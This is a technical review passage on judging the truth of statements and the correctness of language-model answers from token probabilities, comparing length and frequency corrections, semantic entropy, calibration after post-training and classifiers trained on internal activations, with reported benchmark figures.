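SLOR(*s*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log [P(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁) / P(*t*ₖ)]

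Each item in the sum is the context term from the earlier split of a word's log-probability into frequency and context, so SLOR is the average context term. The standard name for the context term is pointwise mutual information.

Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced the formula in 2012, and linguists adopted it to predict how natural people find a sentence. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) explains the reasoning with two equally fluent sentences of the same length, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. Dividing by length alone would still give the sentence about France a higher score, because "France" is a more common word. Subtracting the word frequencies should remove this advantage.

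The correction would also fix the ranking from the poorly informed model, which put "London" above "Oranjestad" as the capital of Aruba. SLOR puts "Oranjestad" first because it had the larger context term.

But SLOR can overcorrect too. Suppose the name of a village in Aruba makes up only one in 10 billion words of text, and the well-informed model gives it a probability of 0.01 as the capital, compared with 0.5 for "Oranjestad". The context makes the village's name 100 million times more probable than usual, but makes "Oranjestad" only 50 million times more probable. The village therefore gets the higher SLOR score, even though the model gave the right answer 50 times the probability. Any very rare word that fits the topic gets a similar boost.

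### How much frequency to subtract

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, let the data determine the size of both corrections. They call their score MORCELA:

MORCELA(*s*) = [log P(*s*) − *β* × Σ log P(*t*ₖ) + *γ*] / *n*

SLOR is the special case where *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0. A smaller *β* weakens the correction for word frequency. A positive *γ* raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones, which offsets the overcorrection from dividing by length. In the made-up example where a sentence loses *a* nats for getting started, setting *γ* to *a* would remove the effect of length completely.

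The table shows the two invented choices about Aruba under different values of *β*. Only the last word differs, so its corrected log-probability determines the ranking, assuming each name is a single token.

| Model | Ending | *β* = 0 | *β* = 0.6 | *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed | Oranjestad | −11.5 | −0.5 | +6.9 |
| Poorly informed | London | −6.9 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Well informed | Oranjestad | −0.7 | +10.4 | +17.7 |
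| Well informed | The village | −4.6 | +9.2 | +18.4 |

The poorly informed model makes the wrong choice without any correction, as does the well-informed model with the full correction. Both models choose correctly when *β* is 0.6.

Tjuatja and colleagues fitted *β* and *γ* to human ratings of 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal, using Pythia and OPT models with 14 million to 30 billion parameters. Every fitted *γ* was positive and every *β* was below 1, so SLOR had overcorrected for both length and frequency. For the two largest Pythia models, fitting *β* and *γ* raised the correlation with the ratings by 0.17, from about 0.49 with SLOR to about 0.66. The correlation between two groups of human raters was 0.86. Most of the gain came from *γ*, and adjusting *β* alone gave little or none.

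The models that matched the ratings better, mostly the larger ones, needed a smaller *β*. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute this to these models' better prediction of rare words from context. The formula in *The Direction of Ignorance*, where a prediction is proportional to P(*w*)^λ × *L*(*w*), also implies that larger models need a smaller *β*. Recovering the contextual support *L*(*w*) requires subtracting λ × log P(*w*) from the log of the prediction, and λ is usually lower in larger models. λ also changes from one position to the next, so a single *β* can only be right on average. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that, for the later models it discusses, the best score for acceptability is PenLP, which corrects only for length.

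Researchers built these scores to predict whether people find a sentence acceptable. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether SLOR or MORCELA can separate true statements from false ones. Kauf and colleagues did a related study of plausible and implausible events, but they used plain log-probability. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) used SLOR to test how models handle sentences with "or", and noted that SLOR's absolute values have no standard interpretation. Anyone using SLOR to label single statements as true or false would first have to find a threshold.

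There is reason to doubt that these corrections would work as well for truth. The sentences used for MORCELA came in equally plausible pairs, so their messages were roughly matched and the corrections mostly had to account for wording. True and false statements also differ in their messages. Subtracting word frequencies doesn't correct for the high probability of a popular myth, whose words predict each other well because people repeat them together. It also doesn't remove the association that makes "brake" more probable than "explorer" in a sentence about a car, which is part of the context term.

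We could fit *β* and *γ* to statements labelled true or false instead of to human ratings. This would give us a very small classifier with the log-probability, the frequency total and the length as its inputs. It might work well, but it could also learn any accidental difference in length between the true and false statements used to fit it.

### Dividing by the probability in a neutral context

For answers to questions, we can ask the model itself how common an answer is. Holtzman and colleagues divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text:

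score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral text)

For one set of questions, the neutral text was just "? the answer is:". Neutral text was used instead of an empty context because GPT-2 and GPT-3 weren't trained to predict excerpts with no preceding text, so their estimates from an empty context varied wildly.

When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." If "Canada" has a probability of 0.05 after the question and 0.001 after the neutral text, the question makes it 50 times more probable. If "U.S. of A." has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.000001, the question makes it 2,000 times more probable, so ranking the answers by this ratio puts the right one first. The ratio removes much of the effect of length as well as rarity, since a long or rare answer has a low probability in both contexts.

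Bayes' rule gives another way to understand the score. If the neutral text contributes nothing except the general subject, then

P(answer | question) / P(answer) = P(question | answer) / P(question)

P(question) is the same for every option, so the method ranks answers by how well each one would predict the question. Rewording an answer should then matter less. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on the sentence "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the reason a log-probability of about −16, which fell to −20 when they changed it to "it was 3:30AM". When they put the reason first and measured the log-probability of the bar closing, it was about −12 with both wordings.

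They compared the method with raw probability and with the average per token on 16 multiple-choice tests. With the largest GPT-3, the method scored highest or tied for highest on ten. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on six of the tests.

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Neutral-context division |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
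| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction raised accuracy by 24.8 points on OpenBookQA but lowered it by 10.2 on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues found that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as that ocean water "evaporates and then condenses in the air". These phrases are likely even without the question, so dividing by their general probability removes an advantage that helped the right answer. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often strange enough to be unlikely even in the neutral context, so the division removes a useful clue that they are wrong.

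The same thing could happen with plain statements. True sentences are more probable partly because people write true messages more often. A correction that removes the whole effect of how common a statement is would remove this part of *d* along with the unwanted spread.

Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that dividing by the number of tokens may already partly correct for word frequency. Byte-pair encoding tends to produce tokens of similar frequency, and it splits rare words into more tokens. If all tokens were equally common, each would add the same amount to the frequency total, and SLOR would rank sentences exactly as the average log-probability per token does.

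Researchers still choose the correction separately for each test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divided the score by the neutral-context probability for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, and by the number of characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and three other tests. It used no correction for matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Such choices can change the conclusions. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six small Norwegian models under two setups that differed in the correction and four other choices. The second ranking was largely the reverse of the first.

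Someone checking a single claim has no test results to guide the choice. Neutral-context division may also be hard to apply, because the sentence has to be split into a context and an answer. "The capital of Aruba is Oranjestad" splits easily before the last word, but "Humans don't need water" has no obvious place to split.

### "It is true that" and "It is false that"

Azaria and Mitchell tried a correction that works on whole statements. They measured the probability of a statement X after the words "It is true that" and again after "It is false that", counting only the tokens of X. If X was more probable after "It is true that", they labelled it true. The score is

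log P(X | "It is true that") − log P(X | "It is false that")

X has the same words and length both times, so every frequency term cancels and the score doesn't need to be divided by length. The method also doesn't need an alternative statement, word counts or a fitted line.

It also has a good theoretical basis. Suppose writers used the first phrase only before true statements and the second only before false ones, and otherwise chose what to write in the usual way. The two probabilities would then be P(*s* | true) and P(*s* | false). By Bayes' rule, their ratio and the overall share of true statements determine how likely *s* is to be true.

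In practice the method did little better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of statements it labelled correctly with OPT-6.7b, where guessing would get about 50%. The last column comes from a replication by Servedio and colleagues.

| Topic | Original (2023) | Replication (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Scientific facts | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Chemical elements | 56.9 | 56.9 |
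| Cities | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Inventions | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| Animals | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| Average | 55.9 | 55.9 |

Statements about companies raise the average considerably, and the other five topics average 53.4%. Cities, inventions and animals have roughly 900 to 1,500 statements each, too few to clearly distinguish their results from guessing.

Servedio and colleagues describe the test differently, as asking the model "Is it true that X?" and looking at the probability of the word "True". But they had the original code, and their figures are so close to the originals that they probably ran the same calculation. Their replication confirms the arithmetic for these statements, but it isn't evidence of how the method would perform on other statements or with newer models.

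Length and word frequency cancel out of the score, so they can't explain the poor result. The problem may be the two phrases. People often write "It is true that" to concede a point before a "but", and seldom to state a plain fact such as what llamas eat. A model can therefore learn what llamas eat without learning that the phrase should make the right diet more probable. The score would then be close to zero for most statements, and small, incidental differences in wording would decide the label.

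The phrases could also shift every statement's score by the same amount. Suppose "It is true that" raises the log-probability of any statement by 1 nat more than "It is false that" does, while being true adds 0.4 nats to a statement's score and being false subtracts 0.4. True statements would score +1.4 and false ones +0.6, so the method would label them all true and be right half the time, even though the score ranked them perfectly. Setting the threshold at the average score would fix this. Azaria and Mitchell did so when they asked the model directly for a verdict, but in this test they took the higher probability. The 55.9% may therefore understate how well the score ranks statements.

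The model was also weak. OPT-6.7b got fewer than half of the facts in BEAR right, and no correction can recover a fact that a model hasn't learned. Srey and colleagues used newer models and got the equivalent of about two thirds correct from uncorrected log-probability, on what are probably the same statements. Better models could account for much of that difference. Some of it may come from common values such as "solid", which probably appear more often in the true statements than in the false ones. That imbalance helps raw probability but not the "It is true that" test, where the frequency of "solid" cancels out.

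## Does probability work better on a model's own answers?

Scoring a model's own answer avoids some of the distortion that affects free-standing sentences, though the results so far aren't clearly better. The score is the probability of the answer given the question, so rare names in the question don't lower it. The question also makes the right words easier to predict, even a rare word like "Oranjestad" when the question asks for the capital of Aruba.

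The wording is also the model's own. "Basketeer" and the misspelled "Duarnt" pushed true sentences to the bottom of Azaria and Mitchell's ranking, but a model would hardly ever write either. In greedy decoding, a common way to generate answers, the program takes the most probable token at every step. The log-probability of a greedy answer *a* to a question *q* is then

log P(*a* | *q*) = Σ log max P(*t*ₖ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)

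where "max" means the probability of the most probable token at that step. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) treats this as a cheap stand-in for the probability of the single most probable answer, which is hard to find. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that the probability of that one answer is enough to measure a model's uncertainty.

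A low probability is easier to interpret in a model's own answer than in a sentence someone else wrote, where it may only mean that the writer chose an odd word. In a greedy answer, each token is the most probable one, so a low token probability means the model split its probability between several continuations. These might be different answers, such as "1859" and "1862", or different ways to start the same answer, such as "Charles" and "It was".

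But a model's own mistakes are harder to catch than false statements made by random replacement. If a one-token greedy answer is wrong, the model must have given it a higher probability than the right answer. Its probability can therefore help identify the mistake only if it is lower than the probabilities of right answers to *other* questions.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity on four models' answers to eight sets of questions. The average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the model. Srey and colleagues got 0.724, within that range, from perplexity on ready-made English statements. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but they give no sign that perplexity works much better on a model's own answers.

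### What remains of length and word frequency

Length still affects an answer's probability, because a model can give the same answer in one word or in a sentence. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 wherever the word appears, and gives each of the five other words in "The capital of France is Paris" 0.8. The one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 and the full sentence 0.29, although the probability of "Paris" is the same in both.

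Asking for short answers in a fixed style reduces this problem. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, recommend using the unadjusted probability for short answers. For long answers, whose total probability is close to zero, they recommend dividing the log-probability by length or scoring only the final answer.

Rare words are a smaller problem with a model's own answers. Models are less likely to have learned obscure facts, so a low probability for an obscure name can be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

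### Longer answers are often wrong

An answer's length can also be a useful sign of whether it is right. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, had models solve maths problems and tested whether various scores could separate right solutions from wrong ones. The problems came from GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition problems) and DeepScaleR (harder problems from several sources). The table gives the AUROC for two Llama models, using the log-probability with and without dividing by length. "Length alone" ranks shorter solutions as more likely to be right.

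| Model and score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, average per token | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, total | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average per token | 0.554 | 0.722 | 0.528 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, total | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.846 |

Dividing the log-probability by length made the score worse in every case. On the two harder sets, this removed most of the signal, and counting tokens worked far better than using the average log-probability.

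The likely reason is that harder problems need longer solutions and models get more of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation and say only that length introduces a "favorable bias". They probably strengthened the link by prompting for a concise solution to problems with one or two steps and a step-by-step format for longer ones.

The ablation also weakens their main result. Their method, TokUR, makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how uncertain the resulting predictions are. On MATH500 with the smaller model, it reached an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.554 for log-probability. But they added up TokUR's scores over all tokens, while they averaged the log-probabilities. When they added up the log-probabilities too, the gap shrank from 0.252 to 0.013.

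Adding up the scores for each token instead of averaging them doesn't help every method. Self-Certainty, which they also tested, measures how far each prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely. This distance is never negative, so the total grows with length and long solutions look more certain. On MATH500, the average had an AUROC of 0.712 and the total only 0.238. Ranking *longer* solutions as better would give 0.237, so the total measured almost nothing except length.

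If length works because it reflects the problem's difficulty, it should help less when choosing between several solutions to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues did divide TokUR by length for that task.

Newer work confirms that length helps predict whether an answer is correct, but the relationship varies between benchmarks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone on MATH-500, across eight models. Models trained for reasoning averaged 0.872 and the others 0.878, so the signal doesn't depend on that training. When the researchers fitted the length score on one benchmark and applied it to another, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, and no other signal they measured transferred as badly.

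*U-Space* (2026) found that the median length of the reasoning text was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths overlapped substantially, so an answer with long reasoning can easily be right.

The average log-probability can also mislead outside maths. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen-2.5-3B, it did worse than guessing on three kinds of logic puzzle, with AUROCs of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.46. They also checked each claim in longer factual texts. Overall, 52.4% of the claims were right, but in the half of the texts with the highest average log-probability, only 45.0% were.

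### Grading that prefers short answers

Length can also seem to predict whether an answer is correct when it doesn't, if the marking method favours short answers. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this in the maths tests by comparing final answers as numbers or formulas. Answers in ordinary language are harder to mark, and many studies have marked them by their word overlap with a reference answer.

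One common measure, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29. Several studies count any answer scoring below 0.5 as wrong, so they would mark this correct answer wrong. The longer answer also has a lower probability than "Paris", so sentence probability would appear to have detected an error.

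Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when marking errors distort a comparison between confidence scores. Let *A* be a score's true AUROC, *u* the share of answers marked right that are right, and *v* the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the score, the measured AUROC is

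*A* × *uv* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) + ½[*u*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *u*)*v*]

If *u* and *v* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still ranks first. That ranking is no longer guaranteed when the errors are related to the score.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Take 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with half of each group right, and a confidence score that is the same for all the short answers and lower for all the long ones. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because the score contains no information about truth. Now suppose the grader judges every short answer accurately but marks every long one wrong. The answers marked right are then 25 short ones, and those marked wrong are 25 short and 50 long. If we count ties as half, the measured AUROC is 0.83.

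Santilli and colleagues then tested eight confidence scores with seven ways of marking answers, using four models of about 7 billion parameters each and four sets of questions. Three of the marking methods measured word overlap (ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and SQuAD F1), and two compared numerical representations of the texts (BERTScore and SentenceBERT). The other two used a second language model to judge the answer, either AlignScore, which was trained for this, or Qwen2.5-72B, which was prompted to do it.

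The method used to mark answers changed which confidence scores ranked highest. Answer length alone was competitive with the real confidence scores under most of the word-overlap and numerical measures, but it came last under the two language-model judges. The rankings of sentence probability and perplexity also changed greatly, and Santilli and colleagues suggest that this explains why sentence probability ranked so highly in some earlier work.

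Four people checked each of 450 answers to test the marking methods, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely. A judge's marks can still share a bias with the confidence scores, especially if the same model produces both.

Santilli and colleagues point out that word frequency could cause the same problem as length. An unusual word lowers an answer's probability and also makes the answer less likely to match the reference. If answers are graded by word overlap, probability could therefore seem to detect errors when it only reflects rare wording.

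### Pooling answers with the same meaning

We can ask a model the same question several times and add up the answers that mean the same thing, instead of scoring one wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed a method of this kind to detect "confabulations", which are arbitrary wrong answers.

The method has another model check whether each answer entails the other, and groups them together if the entailment holds in both directions. It then adds up the probabilities in each group *c* and calculates

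semantic entropy = −Σ P(*c* | *q*) × log P(*c* | *q*)

The result is zero if all the probability is in one group and rises as it spreads over more meanings.

Suppose a model gives ten equally probable answers to a question about France's capital, each worded differently. Eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon. Ordinary entropy treats each wording as a separate answer, so it is 2.30 nats, the same as if the model had named ten different cities. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it is only 0.50 nats here but would be 2.30 for ten different cities. It therefore distinguishes answers that differ mostly in wording from answers that differ in meaning.

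Pooling deals with competition between wordings, but length can still affect the result because the standard version adds up the probabilities of whole answers in each group. Another version divides by length first.

Recent comparisons disagree about whether the extra work is worthwhile. Li and colleagues generated five samples per question for semantic entropy and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. The table shows the average AUROC across their eight sets of questions.

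| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy in all four models while needing only one answer. P(True) did better still in the Qwen models. But semantic entropy beat perplexity on computer code in three of the four models, so which measure does better depends on the task. Perplexity divides by length, so these figures don't show how the total probability would have compared.

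Lau and colleagues found the opposite on questions about pictures, sound and video. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for an entropy that divides by length but doesn't group answers by meaning. On one set of picture questions, semantic entropy reached 0.835, while the best single-answer method reached 0.63. But their own method and an older one that compares the model's internal representations of its answers had higher averages than semantic entropy.

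A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will have low semantic entropy, a weakness that Lau and colleagues note in methods of this kind. Sentence probability has the same weakness, so neither measure will detect a popular myth that a model repeats consistently.

### What post-training does to calibration

A score can be used as the chance that an answer is right only if it is also calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was right.

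Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered without reasoning first, whatever their size. The tests covered trivia and maths, and the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the training penalty, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match its training text. If a model gives its top answers to a group of questions a probability of 70%, but those answers match the training text only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but the claim that training makes these improvements relies on partly proved assumptions and on the experiments.

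This calibration is to the answers in the training text, so it doesn't guarantee truth where most writers repeat a myth.

Post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions or give answers that raters prefer, often makes the model overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Putting the questions in the chat format that users see raised calibration error by another 2.7%.

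It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. They had expected this because preference training doesn't use the penalty that encourages calibration. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning on example answers also made models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on other tokens, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy.

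An overconfident model can still rank its answers well. If post-training raised every confidence score without changing the order, we could correct the scores using questions with known answers.

Reasoning before answering causes a different problem. If *r* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, then

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*)

and the sum covers every line of reasoning the model could have written. Once its reasoning has arrived at "36", the model will usually give "36" a probability near 1, right or wrong, so the probability of the final tokens is a poor measure of confidence. Sampling many lines of reasoning estimates the whole sum, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that this wasn't calibrated on maths either. Base models were underconfident: on primary-school problems their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share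 of the samples.

### Access to the probabilities

Anyone can compute these scores for a model whose weights are public. The developer of a commercial model decides whether to return token probabilities. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

According to an error message quoted by a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reasoning models in the GPT-5 series don't support log-probabilities. But in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, though not when also requiring the output to follow a fixed structure. These are user reports about particular versions, and later models may behave differently.

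Log-probabilities weren't yet available for Google's Gemini models through the interface that imitates OpenAI's, according to a reply in the thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum. This doesn't settle whether Gemini's own interface provides them.

When a model's token probabilities aren't available, we can sample several answers and count how many share a meaning. Asking the model how confident it is takes just one answer, but in Li and colleagues' tests its AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.68 on questions. Lau and colleagues instead had a small public model read GPT-4o's answers and supply the probabilities and internal representations that their method needs. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did. In further tests on a public model's answers, substitute models ranked the answers almost as well as the model itself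 did, with AUROCs of 0.840 to 0.875 compared with 0.876. But the substitutes' scores were less reliable estimates of the chance of error, because they partly reflected differences between the substitute and the original model.

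## Are classifiers trained on internal states more reliable?

In most direct comparisons, a classifier trained on a model's internal states separates true sentences from false ones better than the probability of the words does. But the classifier is trained on labelled examples, while the probability is usually used without such training. When researchers use the same labels to train a score on the model's outputs, the classifier's advantage shrinks, and on some tasks it almost disappears.

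### How SAPLMA works

Azaria and Mitchell call their classifier SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. They expected it to work because information about whether a sentence is true helps a model predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the writer is more likely to go on to describe the other planets.

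They ran each statement through a language model and saved one layer's activations at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers. They used two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, which have 32 layers each, and tested the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and last layers separately.

These numbers go into a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A last unit combines the outputs of the third layer into a number between 0 and 1, and SAPLMA labels the statement true if this number is above 0.5. The network has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, and training goes through the labelled statements five times.

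The 6,084 statements cover six topics. Azaria and Mitchell trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier tested on cities, for example, was trained without any statements about cities, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which countries often end a true statement about a city. The table gives the percentage of statements labelled correctly at the best layer for each model, averaged over three training runs.

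| Topic tested | Statements | OPT-6.7b, 20th layer | LLaMA-2-7b, 16th layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81.3 | 92.2 |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 60.6 | 77.7 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Inventions | 876 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | | 71.0 | 83.0 |

These averages slightly overstate accuracy, because Azaria and Mitchell identified the best layer from the test results. The other four layers averaged 64% to 69% for OPT and 71% to 81% for LLaMA-2, and someone who had to choose a layer in advance might have picked one of those layers.

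Two checks make it less likely that the classifier merely memorised statements or picked up on their style. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the classifier fit only 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. When they trained the same classifier on the internal representations of BERT, an older and smaller model, it got only 54.3% of the test statements right.

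### Sentences the model wrote itself

SAPLMA did worse on text that OPT had produced. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a true statement, let it write the next sentence greedily, and kept 245 sentences that made a factual claim. Three people checked these on the web and found that just under half were true. SAPLMA, now trained on all six topics, labelled 62% of the 245 sentences correctly using OPT's last layer.

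Much of the problem was the threshold. The classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, although it ranked them fairly well (AUROC 0.76). Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, 0.87, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. That test used only about 170 sentences, so the margin of error is around 7 percentage points either way. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether each of the 245 sentences was true, it agreed with the human checkers on 84%.

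### The missing comparison

Azaria and Mitchell write that SAPLMA significantly outperforms simple sentence probability, but they give no accuracy for sentence probability, either on the 6,084 statements or on OPT's own sentences. Their evidence against it is the hand-picked example sentences and the "It is true that" test, which averaged 56% but doesn't measure plain sentence probability.

In later work by Srey and colleagues, log-probabilities could be used to label about two thirds of what are probably the same statements correctly. That is not far below SAPLMA's 71% for OPT, but the log-probabilities come from newer models, which have probably learned more of the facts.

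Mahaut and colleagues compared the two methods within the same models, and a copy of SAPLMA clearly beat average log-probability. However, they trained the copy on about 54,000 statements of the same kinds as the test statements. Judging a new statement about a birthplace is easier for a classifier trained on thousands of them than judging statements on an unfamiliar topic was for SAPLMA.

### Ranking a thousand answers

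*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison on short factual answers. It tests whether a score ranks right answers above wrong ones *to the same question*. It uses about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which record label represents a musician. The models tested are instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

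For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. This resembles AUROC, but it compares answers only within a question, so a scoring method can't do better just by giving higher scores to answers to easier questions.

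They compared a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with three scores from the model's output: the probability of the answer given the question, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma.

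| Answer | Right? | Probability | Length-corrected | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
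| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The classifier orders all eight pairs correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, the usual threshold for labeling an answer true. If we had used it to label the answers one at a time, it would have labeled both right answers false.

Across all the questions, the classifier ranked answers better than every output score, for each of the three models and each of the four subjects. Its average relative lead over the best output score was 40%. For example, if that score had put 50% of pairs in the right order, a 40% lead would mean the classifier got 70% right. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output score in every case, and it did especially well in Llama, where the two probability scores were much further behind. Asking the model to judge whether an answer is true can therefore recover much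 of the information that the answer's probability misses.

The classifier's lead was much smaller when Gekhman and colleagues used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000. The most probable answer was right for 22.3% of questions on average, and the answer the classifier scored highest was right for 23.7%. The model's ordinary greedy answer was right for 21.2%. No method could have exceeded 44.3%, because the other questions had no right answer among the samples. A score can also rank most pairs of answers correctly and still rank a wrong answer first.

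On about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples. Such an answer has a very low probability, so no probability threshold could have identified it as correct.

### Longer answers

In a longer answer, the choice of tokens a method uses matters. For example, in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" answers the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had a language model pick out the tokens that contain the answer, then applied each method to those tokens alone (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*).

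Using the answer tokens improved both the logits and the classifier. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7B, averaging the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.60. Taking the lowest logit among the answer tokens raised it to 0.75, which was better than a classifier applied to the last token of the text (0.71). The classifier reached 0.85 when applied to the answer tokens. For Llama-3-8B, using the answer tokens brought the two methods close together, at 0.79 for the logits and 0.83 for the classifier. Some of the gap between two methods can therefore come from applying one to the right tokens and the other to the whole text.

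The classifier's lead was largest on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can work out who a pronoun refers to. The classifier reached 0.92 and 0.93 in the two models, and no output score exceeded 0.63.

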